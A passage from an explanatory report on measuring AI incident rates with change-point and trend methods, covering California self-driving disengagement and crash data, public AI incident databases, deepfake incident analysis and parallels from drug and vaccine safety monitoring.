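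The formula for k from the CUSUM shows how strong this effect is. For rates of 40.09 and 13.35, k is 24.3 incidents per 1,000 hours. The best-fitting change-point is therefore at the end of the record for a driver with a steady rate of 30, which is always above k, and at the beginning for a driver with a steady rate of 20, which is always below it. Li's method averages over the plausible dates, which moves the estimates away from the ends, but a driver with a consistently high rate still appears to have improved late. Equal rates across drivers are a poor assumption for teenagers, so these dates are probably the least trustworthy of the set.

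The same assumption is more reasonable for many copies of one AI system, and the self-driving cars that companies test in California provide a way to check it.

### Trends in California's test data

California has let companies test self-driving cars on public roads since 2014, with a person in the driver's seat who can take over. Companies must report disengagements, and since December 2017 the reports have included exact dates. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed the first two years of dated reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. The four companies reported 479 disengagements in about 4.3 million miles.

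As in the vehicle model from the section on exposure time, all of a company's cars share a rate per mile that can vary with the date. The researchers compared four shapes for this rate. One was the Musa–Okumoto curve from software engineering,

λ0(t) = θ2 / (1 + θ1·θ2·t)

in which the rate starts at θ2 and falls ever more slowly without reaching zero. (If θ1 is zero, the rate is constant.) The Gompertz and Weibull curves assume that the expected number of disengagements approaches a ceiling, as if the system had a limited stock of faults. The fourth shape was a spline, a flexible curve built from several smooth pieces, which can speed up and slow down repeatedly.

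Of the three simple curves, the Gompertz had the best AIC for Waymo and Cruise, the Weibull for Pony AI, and the Musa–Okumoto for Zoox. On these curves, Cruise's rate fell from about 0.2 to 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles over the two years, and Waymo's fell from about 0.1 to 0.05. Zoox's stayed at 0.6. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, but all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that were driving about ten miles a day, so the drop isn't strong evidence about its fleet.

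Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengage than others, after accounting for mileage, and found almost no difference. One would expect this of cars running the same software, and it is quite unlike the result for the teenagers. The test may have missed modest differences, though, because Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each and Cruise's averaged about 0.5.

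In September 2026, Pan and colleagues reanalysed the 479 events. They used monthly totals for each company and assumed that the rate changes by a constant percentage each month. The table gives their results, with 95% intervals that allow for overdispersion. The last column shows how much better the spline fitted than the best simple curve in the earlier study.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate | Variance relative to Poisson | AIC advantage of the spline |
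|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) | 2.0 | 13.5 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) | 3.0 | 19.0 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) | 1.1 | −1.1 |

Waymo's estimated fall of 2% a month would matter if it were reliable, since it adds up to about 40% over two years. Under a plain Poisson model, the estimate is 1.9 standard errors below zero, which is borderline. But the variance of Waymo's monthly counts is twice that expected under a Poisson model, so the standard error should be about 1.4 times as large, which puts the estimate only 1.3 standard errors below zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring and not report progress. The rate may still have changed, since the interval includes both a 70% fall over the two years and a rise of more than a quarter.

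Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, set up a public repository that includes the cleaned disengagement and mileage files, so anyone can try another model on them. The repository also includes laboratory tests of image classifiers and AI incidents drawn mostly from news reports. Zheng and colleagues warn that the news-based incidents cannot be used to estimate the probability of an incident, because exposure is unknown and reporting may be incomplete.

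### What a change-point model would add

Both studies of the California data fit trends rather than change-points, so they can show that Cruise's rate declined but not whether any company's rate jumped on a particular date.

Such jumps may have occurred at Waymo and Pony AI, where the monthly counts scatter widely around the trend and the spline fits much better than any simple curve. Neither is true for Cruise and Zoox. Waymo's cars hardly differ from each other, so its extra variation seems to be between months. This suggests that something affected the whole fleet at once, perhaps a software release, a move to different streets or new instructions to the test drivers. Pan and colleagues' correction treats all of this variation as noise. A change-point model would instead test whether a few steps explain it, and estimate their timing and size.

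Waymo's record is long enough that only large changes in its rate could be detected. If the rate had halved midway through its mileage, G would be about 25, or 12.5 after dividing by the extra variance, which is above the threshold for a change at an unknown date. If the rate had fallen by a third, G would be 9.0, or 4.4 after the same correction, which is below the threshold. Zoox's record has only 58 disengagements, so a change would have to be even larger to be detected.

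### What a disengagement measures

A disengagement happens when the system detects a fault and hands over control, or when the test driver decides that it isn't safe to continue. Most disengagements don't involve a crash, and the count depends partly on human judgment. If test drivers come to trust the car and intervene less, disengagements fall even if the software is no better. Pan and colleagues point out that the count also leaves out dangerous driving that the test driver doesn't interrupt. The driver's readiness to take over therefore affects the count in the same way that the reporting probability affects other records, and a new training manual could easily change it.

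Differences in routes also complicate comparisons. Zoox's rate was seven times Waymo's, which could be partly because Zoox tested on harder streets in downtown San Francisco. In Waymo's published benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If a fleet matched those rates in each city and cut San Francisco's share of its miles from half to a quarter, with the rest in Phoenix, its overall rate would fall by 27%.

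Software and routes also tend to change together. A company that has just improved its software may start testing it on busier streets, so the improvement could lead to a higher incident rate. A change-point model would date that rise correctly but would not separate the effect of the software from the effect of the streets. Hong and colleagues note that the California data lack details such as the type of road, the speed and the vehicle model. Even with those details, an analyst could separate the effects only if the old and new software had both driven on the same kinds of road.

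### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Crashes are a more direct measure of harm, and driverless fleets have now driven far enough for their crash rates to be estimated. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

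These comparisons depend on several adjustments. Waymo must report even minor contact to the federal road-safety regulator, while most human crash data come from police reports. Waymo's benchmark therefore assumes that the police never hear about 32% of human injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, broadly agrees. It covers 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the rate per mile 68% below that of human drivers. According to Smart Cities Dive, the rates were 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. Carrier Management (2026) gives the underlying count, 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, and reports 81% fewer injury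 crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that the sample there was small.

Insurance claims provide another check that doesn't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with newer cars with driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

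All these figures compare levels and don't test whether the fleet's own rate has changed. Waymo's totals are also cumulative, so recent changes have little effect on them. In March, Waymo (2026) reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes after 220 million miles. If the injury rate had then been twice as high from April to June, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only to 79%, which few readers would notice. But comparing that quarter with the earlier miles would have given a G of about 20, well above every threshold mentioned so far. The actual June figure was still 82%, which makes a jump of that size very unlikely. Subtracting each release from the next would give counts and miles by quarter, as long as Waymo hadn't revised its older data or definitions.

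Such a fleet would take longer to detect a rise in the rate of more serious crashes, because they are rarer. By the calculation in the previous section, confirming that a rate has doubled takes as many miles as would produce about 18 crashes, on average, at the old rate. For injury crashes, that is 27 million miles, or about seven weeks at Waymo's recent pace of four million miles a week. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries have happened about once per 90 million miles, so confirming a doubling would take 1.6 billion miles, or roughly eight years.

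Total mileage for the industry is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US self-driving cars had 9.4 incidents with injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, while miles driven rose 3.3-fold. They calculated total mileage by dividing Waymo's mileage by its market share, using the average of two estimates, 49% and 68%. With either share alone, the 2025 rate would be between about 4.3 and 7.4. The rate would still fall by between a fifth and a half, but two yearly figures are not enough to determine when it fell.

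IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available, and it called for better federal monitoring. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, given that a crash occurred. For example, if a fleet's share of rear-end crashes rises after an update, something has probably changed. But if an update doubled the rate of every type of crash, the mix would stay the same and the method would not detect the increase.

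Waymo breaks its crash rates down by city, severity and crash type. To link a shift in these rates to a software update, an analyst would also need the crashes and miles for each software version. Pan and colleagues say event logs should include the version. Data from a staged rollout would be the most useful. If cars with the old and new versions drive in the same cities in the same weeks, changes in traffic, weather or reporting should affect both groups equally, so an analyst could attribute a difference between their rates to the software with much more confidence.

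## What change-point analysis of public incident databases shows

For most AI systems, nobody publishes usage figures comparable to Waymo's mileage, and the only public record of incidents comes from news stories. Two collections of these stories, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, are large enough to search for change-points.

### How a case gets into a database

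The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors read an article about an incident and submit it, so the count could fall because a few of them got busy. Editors then decide whether the article describes a new incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain that the database records public allegations, and that including one is not a judgment on whether it is true.

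The editors' rules also change. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes years of work on the guidelines as technologies and harms changed, and the AI Incident Database describes its criteria as "a growing rule set". If a new rule admits a kind of case that editors used to reject, the count rises from then on. A change-point model may date the rule change correctly while the analyst looks for the cause in the technology instead.

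The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system that uses a news service to process over 150,000 articles a day and group those about the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and everything else. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the monitor works in a rolling four-day window, so later articles about an incident can become a separate entry. For example, a death might count once when it happens, again when the family sues and again when the case settles.

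Removing duplicates and articles about general patterns left the researchers with one individual case from the monitor's 8 matching entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2024, and three from its 77 for 2025. The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but its entries vary enormously in size. Its 12 matching entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two entries.

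The monitor's method has also changed. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the method it used before November 2024, so an analyst should expect a change-point at that date even if the true incident rate stayed the same. Adding a step to the model at that date would absorb the effect of the new method, but it would also absorb any real change in the same month.

Mengesha and colleagues break the reporting probability into six filters. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record on, and then the database's maintainers have to pick it up and judge it to be within scope. If each filter lets through 70% of cases, 12% reach the database. If one filter then lets through 90%, the recorded count rises by 29% even if the number of incidents stays the same.

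Neither collection includes exposure. The closest thing is the monitor's count of all AI news. The OECD notes that coverage of incidents has grown but has fallen as a share of that total. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* similarly tracks the shares of coverage for 14 themes, some growing and some shrinking. These shares measure journalists' attention, so if a month of product launches doubles other AI news, the share about incidents roughly halves, even if AI use and the frequency of harm stay the same.

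### What mandatory reporting adds

A legal duty to report should make the reporting probability higher and steadier, although the count will probably jump when the duty begins. The duty may not cover exposure, such as miles driven. US federal rules require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025 that matched their question, but they had to estimate the miles themselves. California requires companies that test self-driving cars there to report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year.

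Laws written for AI in general are narrower. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as they stood in May 2026. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, companies must report serious incidents with high-risk systems to national authorities, and Article 55 sets a similar duty for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. No authority has to combine or publish these reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to a handful of frontier developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The retailer's excessive refunds described in the first section would not count under either state law.

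| Source | What it collects | Public? | Published exposure data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Allegations of harm or near harm, mostly from news | Yes | None |
| OECD monitor | News events that language models classify as incidents or hazards | Yes | None |
| California's rules for test cars | All collisions | Yes | Miles driven |
| US federal crash reports | Crashes above a set severity | Yes | None |
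| EU AI Act, Articles 73 and 55 | Serious incidents | No duty to publish | None |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | No duty to publish | None |

The EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, which could produce exposure data inside companies. The Act does not specify how to analyse the data.

### Delay and media attention

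California's records provide an official count for checking a news database. Abraham and colleagues made this comparison in April 2026 with 75 vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025. They wanted to know whether such data could place a type of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", much as health agencies classify epidemics.

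The researchers first had to deal with late reports. The mean delay between an incident and a report was 170 days, but a few very late articles account for much of that. They fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, here with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. The median delay under this distribution is e^2.84, or about 17 days.

Reporting delays make incident counts for the newest months too low, so a change-point model can falsely detect an improvement. To correct for this, the researchers scale up the last six months of vehicle counts. They chose six months as the time within which 95% of reports arrive, but on their fitted curve only about 82% do. Scaling up also magnifies random variation. Suppose a month will eventually have 10 incidents on average, and a fifth of them are in the database so far. Multiplying the count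 by five gives the right average, but the variance becomes 50, five times that of a Poisson count with the same average. For detecting change-points, it would be better to leave out the last few months.

Media attention matters less if the analyst counts incidents instead of articles. The 75 incidents had 565 reports. The variance was more than 12 times the mean when the researchers counted reports by publication date, but 1.2 times when they counted incidents by the date they happened. The second ratio is close to that of a Poisson process.

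Even a count of incidents depends on which ones attract enough attention to be reported. Over the whole record, the fitted number of vehicle incidents per month rose about 3.5-fold, while Abraham and colleagues estimate that deployment grew roughly a hundredfold. The cars may have become much safer, but reporting has surely changed too. News outlets covered a Waymo car touching a bus in 2016, but they might not cover a similar collision today.

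### News reports against official collision reports

Over the period covered by both records, the correlation between monthly incidents in the news database and monthly collisions in the official California record was 0.123. The phases assigned to the two records agreed 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% expected by chance, for a Cohen's κ of 0.062 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical methods applied to the news database alone cannot recover the phases in the official record.

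Both measures make the database look worse than it is, because neither could have come close to 1. Official collisions averaged about 11 a month, with a standard deviation of perhaps 5. If the database had recorded a random 6 or 7% of them, the correlation would have been only about 0.4, because counts averaging less than one a month are mostly noise. The observed correlation of 0.123 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.34, so the database probably tracked the official counts somewhat less well than a random sample would have.

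The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. The rules put these months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, which never appears in the official record, so κ could not have exceeded 0.40. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

The paper's dates for the shared period also don't match its month count. January 2019 to February 2025 spans 74 months, but the paper counts 85. The correlation would be weak with either number. The phase comparison is more doubtful, because any extra months in which one record had no data would have lowered the agreement.

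The records do not cover the same events either. The database includes Teslas with a human driver in charge, incidents outside California, and a navigation app that directed drivers toward a wildfire. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from different definitions and would remain even if journalists reported every incident.

### Which change-points matched

Abraham and colleagues also ran PELT, the method that finds the best set of change-points for a given penalty, on both records.

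| Record | Change-points | Months after January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| News database | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 | 25, 45, 70 |
| Official collisions | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 | 15, 25, 35, 55, 70 |

Only two of the five change-points in the official data also appear in the news record, which the researchers take as further evidence that the database misses important shifts. But they looked for changes in the number of collisions, not collisions per mile. Test cars in California drove 1.05 million miles in August 2023, the date of one of the change-points, compared with a monthly average of about 490,000 between December 2020 and November 2024. At a constant rate per mile, that month would have had more than twice the average number of collisions.

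The researchers link the change-points in the official record to the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise's operations in October 2023, both of which changed how much the cars drove. Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none because its cars were off the road. In the news database, the suspension coincided with a small rise in incidents, which the paper attributes to the extra coverage. The official record is a good check on how many collisions happened, but without mileage data, it can't be used to tell when the collision rate changed.

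All the dates in the table also fall a multiple of five months after January 2019. This suggests the search tried only every fifth month, as some software does by default to save time. If so, there were 14 possible dates, and three change-points placed at random among them would match at least two of the official five about 27% of the time. The two matches are therefore weak evidence that the analysis detected anything. One of them, November 2024, also falls in the final months, for which late reports are still missing.

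Another problem is that the researchers used a penalty of 2.43 for both records. Relative to the variance of the news counts, this is below AIC's penalty of 4, so some of the three change-points in the news record could easily be noise. They tuned the penalty for the vehicle data partly by how well the resulting change-points lined up with known events, so that alignment cannot be used as evidence that the change-points are real.

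Abraham and colleagues calculated a rate for the four years in which they had mileage. The database had 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. A straight line fitted to the monthly rates falls by 0.023 per million miles each month, with a p-value of 0.274. Over four years, that would be a drop of about 1.1 per million, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 3 to a rise of 0.9. They nonetheless suggest that growing deployment, not growing risk, explains the number of incidents. That may be right, but the data are also compatible with a rising rate. The incidents also come from several states, while the mileage covers only California.

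More mileage data was available, and Hong and colleagues had already used California's figures for December 2017 to November 2019 in their study of disengagements. Looking for change-points in official collisions per official mile would be a much better test of whether news reports can reveal a change in the rate.

### The deepfake break of March 2022

For deepfakes there is no official count and no mileage. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and built their exposure index from the GitHub stars, or bookmarks, of eight software projects. A star counts fully when a user adds it and loses half its weight every 24 months:

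exposure in month t = the sum, over earlier months s, of (new stars in s) × 0.5^((t − s)/24)

They modelled the expected number of incidents using this index as the offset, along with a smooth trend over time and Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of media attention. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, though the p-value was 0.121. They then subtracted the logarithm of each month's expected count from the logarithm of its actual count and ran PELT on the differences. PELT found change-points in July 2020 and March 2022. For the 43 months from March 2022, the difference averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its overall mean. The paper calls this an irreversible shift and links it to the mainstream release of the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion.

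Neither Roop nor FaceFusion existed in March 2022. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates Roop's project page to 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's to 17 August 2023. Dehghani and Saberi (2025), in *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content*, give release dates of 25 June and 20 August 2023. By the Ecosyste.ms dates, the programs appeared 14 and 17 months after the change they supposedly caused. Abraham and colleagues themselves write in an appendix to their paper that Roop set off a "viral explosion" in 2023.

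The estimated date of the break is unstable. When the researchers repeated the analysis to test other half-lives, even the run with the original 24-month half-life put the main break at a new date, September 2021. With a lower penalty, PELT splits the record into five segments and puts the big rise in January 2023. That fits the raw counts, which averaged 0.7 a month from October 2021 to December 2022 and 6.7 a month over the next two years. A single step fits the raw counts better if it is placed in January 2023 rather than March 2022, by roughly 80 on the scale of G.

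The earlier date therefore depends on the adjustments, and several of them are questionable:

- The researchers rescaled the exposure index to run from 10 to 100, so it rises exactly tenfold from its lowest point to its highest, however much the number of stars grew. An offset has to be proportional to exposure, and this one isn't.
- The 60 months before March 2022 contain only about 14 incidents, so most of them have none. Zero has no logarithm, and the results for those months depend on whatever number takes its place.
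- The fitted curve already includes an accelerating trend. The differences show how far the counts were from that curve, which is not the same as the incident rate.
- A different allowance for overdispersion fitted the counts much better, by about 25 on the scale of G. The researchers rejected it partly because it left the differences too smooth for change-point detection. They report that the split between a quiet period and a later active one survives either way.

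That split is hard to dispute, since incidents rose from about one every five months to several a month. It is less clear whether deepfakes became more harmful per use, because GitHub stars do not count uses, and people who make deepfakes with a commercial website or phone app may never visit GitHub. Roop's developers say on its page that they have discontinued the program but that it still works, so halving its weight every two years may not reflect actual use.

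The claim that the shift was irreversible also depends on the penalty. In the five-segment version, the last eight months average more incidents per month (13.2) than any other segment, but the adjusted signal is almost back to its average because the exposure index had grown so much. The researchers acknowledge that this could mean the risk per use has fallen or that stars have grown faster than use.

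They apply the same signal to policies, comparing the three months before each one with the three months after. TikTok's August 2020 policy update appears to have reduced risk by 1.78 standard deviations (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests). But at 0.2 or 0.3 incidents a month, three months contain less than one incident on average, so one incident more or less could have produced or removed the effect.

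### The case for expert judgement

Abraham and colleagues propose that experts declare the phase after looking at the data and the models together, rather than letting statistical results determine it. They describe the framework's contribution as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it" in the abstract of a conference version.

The researchers argue in part that people will make such declarations anyway. In early 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found fraud on an industrial scale. The researchers also compare the situation to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had to act on incomplete case counts and used phases to decide what to do.

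Experts also have information that the counts omit. For the vehicle incidents, the researchers excluded Teslas, read the reports and used what they knew about the companies. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. The last two roughly match the start and end of the period with the most collisions in the official record.

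This is a useful way to reconstruct exposure when nobody has published it, but a much weaker test of experts, because the researchers had the official record and knew what had happened to Cruise. In a fair test, people would commit to dates before seeing the official data. The researchers also assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so more incidents mean more miles. Experts using this assumption can find changes in deployment but would miss an update that made the cars more dangerous. The paper acknowledges that its turning points concern deployment and not underlying risk.

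### Comparing two periods

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, which shares three authors with Abraham and colleagues' paper, has a less ambitious aim. Mengesha and colleagues estimate total harm and total exposure in two periods and compare how fast each grew, without trying to date a change. They call the trend "Escalating" if exposure and harm per unit of exposure both rise, and "Mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per unit falls. When exposure falls, the trend is "Concentrating" if harm per unit rises and "Receding" if it falls.

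In the study of chatbots and self-harm, harm grew about 1.7-fold and exposure about 3-fold, which suggests the classification "Mitigating". To account for uncertainty, the researchers treat each estimate as the median of a log-normal distribution. The 95% range extends a factor of 2 either way for harm and a factor of 1.5 for exposure. They then draw many random pairs of values from these distributions and classify each pair.

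The resulting weights are 58.6% for "Mitigating", 9.8% for "Escalating" and 31.6% for "Unclassifiable". Under the stated assumptions, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. To limit overconfidence when the direction is uncertain, the method subtracts the smaller figure from the larger and divides only the difference, about 69%, between "Mitigating" and "Escalating". Reading 58.6% as the probability that chatbots improved therefore understates how strongly the model supports that conclusion.

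The model's assumptions are more doubtful than its arithmetic. Harm per conversation is the share of bad responses in OpenAI's figures, averaged over each year, so the improvement was already in the input. The model also draws errors in harm and exposure independently, even though the researchers calculated harm from exposure, so an error in exposure would affect both.

The framework shows more clearly than a bare count when the data are insufficient. Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after face recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. For the scams, the AI Incident Database had 13 matching entries in 2024 and 21 in 2025, but nobody knew how many people the scammers had approached.

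The rules count a draw as unclassifiable if exposure changes by less than about 5%, however much harm changes. If a company knew that use had stayed the same and that incidents had tripled, the method would still return "Unclassifiable", even though simply comparing the rates would show the increase.

Comparing two periods also hides changes within each period. Suppose a chatbot has 10 incidents per million conversations throughout one year. The next year, use doubles. The rate is still 10 in January, a bad update raises it to 30 from February to April, and a fix lowers it to 5 for the rest of the year. With equal use each month, the second year averages 11.7 per million, so the method would lean toward "Escalating" even though the rate since May has been half what it was in the first year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Monthly counts would reveal the effects of both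 the update and the fix, but only if there were enough incidents, and the OECD's entries on chatbots and self-harm traced back to just three individual cases in all of 2025.

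## Evidence from drug and vaccine safety monitoring

Medical regulators have worked for decades with records that, like the public AI databases, are incomplete and lack user counts. They screen these records routinely. A few researchers have tried change-point methods on the same data, in one case comparing them directly with the routine screen.

### Voluntary reports and the standard screen

An adverse event is any harm that follows the use of a medical product, whether or not the product caused it. In the US, patients and doctors may report one if they wish, while manufacturers must pass on those they hear about. Izem, Sanchez-Kam and colleagues (2018), in *Sources of Safety Data and Statistical Strategies for Design and Analysis*, cite an expert estimate that the Food and Drug Administration's drug database contains 1 to 10% of the adverse reactions that patients experience. The share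 also varies by disease. For serious events, one comparison put it at 0.7% for type 2 diabetes and 47.3% for multiple sclerosis. (The FDA moved these data to a new system, AEMS, in March 2026.)

The database doesn't record how many people took each drug, so it can't provide a rate. Australia's regulator, the TGA, gives the same warning about its own database and adds that publicity and the amount of use affect how many reports a product receives.

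The standard screen avoids the need for a user count by comparing reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, measures whether an event is over-represented among a product's reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of the product's reports that mention the event and b is the number that don't, while c and d are the same counts for all other products. Suppose a drug has 200 reports, and 10 of them (5%) mention fainting. Other drugs have 100,000 reports, and 1,000 of them (1%) mention fainting. The PRR is 5. A common rule is to investigate if the PRR is at least 2, at least three reports mention the event, and a chi-squared statistic, used to guard against chance results, is at least 4. *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment Based on Real‐World Analysis* applies this rule to prostate cancer drugs. The fainting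 example meets all three conditions, with a chi-squared statistic of 32.

If the drug's sales double, a and b both double and the PRR stays the same, which is the method's main attraction. But the PRR also stays the same if the drug becomes twice as likely to cause every kind of harm.

Analysts usually pool all reports since the drug's launch, so the PRR responds slowly to change. Suppose an older drug has received 100 reports a quarter for ten years, 1% of them about fainting, and the share then jumps to 5%. The 4,000 earlier reports dilute the new ones, so the PRR takes 14 quarters to reach 2. A CUSUM set to detect a rise from one fainting report a quarter to five, with a threshold of 5, would typically raise an alarm after two or three quarters. If a new drug has a 5% share from the start, the PRR reaches 5 in the first quarter, but a change-point method has no earlier level to compare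 with.

According to guidance from the EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, screens of this kind have detected many adverse reactions earlier than other methods did, but not all types of reaction.

### Two jumps in reports about a neurostimulator

In *Signal detection using change point analysis in postmarket surveillance* (2015), FDA researchers Xu, Kass-Hout and colleagues tried change-point analysis on reports about one model of neurostimulator, an implant that sends electrical pulses to nerves. They counted the reports of "loss of therapy", including battery problems, infections and overstimulation, in each month from 2000 to 2012.

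The researchers used Taylor's method, which subtracts the overall monthly average from each month's count and keeps a running sum of the differences. If reports were low before a change and high after it, the sum falls and then rises, and the turning point marks the date of the change. To test whether the turn could be due to chance, they shuffled the series 1,000 times and checked how often the shuffled series produced a running sum with as wide a range as the real one. They then split the record at the change and repeated the test on each part, as in binary segmentation.

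The two main change-points were June 2008 (20 reports) and May 2011 (51 reports). A second method, which looks for changes in variance, gave June 2008 and April 2011. April and May 2011 are the same change, because the second method dates a change to the last month before it and Taylor's method dates it to the first month after. The agreement between the methods is weaker confirmation than it seems, because higher counts tend to vary more, so one rise can trigger both.

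The researchers then looked for explanations. The device had battery and other failures around June 2008, which would be a real increase in the incident rate. In May 2011, the FDA approved it for wider use, so exposure grew as more patients had one. The researchers also suspected that reports were missing from October and November 2009, which had only two and three reports during a period of high counts. This one record therefore probably contains changes in the incident rate, exposure and the reporting probability, which the change-point method could not separate.

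Taylor's method also found three changes in 2006 and 2007, in months with one or two reports. They were statistically significant because most months around them had none, but Xu and colleagues thought them too small to justify an investigation. They didn't calculate a PRR for the device, so the study can't show which approach would have detected a problem first.

### How large a rise the methods can detect

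*Change Point Analysis for Detecting Vaccine Safety Signals* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2021) tested three methods on simulated reports, where the true change was known. Each record had 28 periods, and the expected count rose halfway through. The study simulated 1,000 records for each of 25 combinations of five starting levels (from 1 to 100 reports per period) and five sizes of increase (from 1.5-fold to 50-fold). A method succeeded if it placed the change within one period of the true date.

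Taylor's method did best overall, but its sensitivity, the share of real changes it found, ranged from 7% to 100%. The table compares some of its results with G, the measure of evidence from the section on complete records, calculated here for counts equal to their expected values. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, the share of unchanged points where the method reports no change. A method that never reports a change therefore scores 50%.

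| Reports per period before | Increase | G | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 1.4 | 53% |
| 5 | 1.5-fold | 7.0 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.5-fold | 14.1 | 80% |
| 1 | 3-fold | 14.7 | 80% |
| 1 | 5-fold | 40.8 | 95% |
| 50 | 1.5-fold | 70.5 | 98% |
| 5 | 3-fold | 73.3 | 98% |

Sensitivity varied almost entirely because the records contained different amounts of evidence. A 50% rise from 10 reports per period and a tripling from 1 report per period give nearly the same G, and the method did equally well on both. The 7% comes from the first row, where a typical record has 14 reports before the change and 21 after it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

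The positive predictive value, the share of reported changes that were real, ranged from 25% to 85%. A value of 25% means three false changes were reported for every real one. If the 25% came from the setting with 7% sensitivity, as seems almost certain, 100 records gave about 7 real changes and 21 false ones. At 85%, with every real change found, 100 records would give 100 real changes and about 18 false ones. The number of false changes is similar in both cases, so the predictive value was low mainly because the method found so few real changes.

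The Bayesian method did worst, with a balanced accuracy of only 52% for a 50% rise from 10 reports. This is probably because You and colleagues counted a change only if a single date had a probability above 90%. Their rule can therefore miss an almost certain change if its date is uncertain. In the booking assistant's record, the most likely date had a probability of 45%, because neighbouring dates were also plausible.

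These results are discouraging for AI incident databases built from news reports. The AI Incident Database averaged less than one vehicle incident a month in the years with mileage data. With 28 months of data at one incident a month, Taylor's method would miss about four in ten threefold increases in the incident rate.

### A change-point caused by publicity

You et al. then applied the methods to 155 real Korean reports, from 2008 to 2014, of fainting or dizziness after vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV). Taylor's method and one of the others found a change in the second quarter of 2013, when the average rose from 3.2 reports a quarter to 12. G for this rise is above 60, so it was almost certainly not due to chance.

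In March 2013, reports from Japan had linked the vaccine to two syndromes, one of which causes dizziness and fainting, and the story spread worldwide. British and European regulators later found no good evidence that the vaccine caused either syndrome. You et al. attribute the Korean rise to the publicity, and regard the method as a success because it detected public concern that needed a response. If the method had been used to test whether the vaccine had become more dangerous, though, this detection would have been a false alarm.

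They also looked for changes in the PRR's lower confidence limit and in the percentage of reports that mentioned fainting or dizziness, and found none. This suggests that other reports about the vaccine also increased, so the percentage stayed about the same. Publicity about one specific harm might instead raise that harm's share of reports, which would also raise the PRR.

### Which approach signals first

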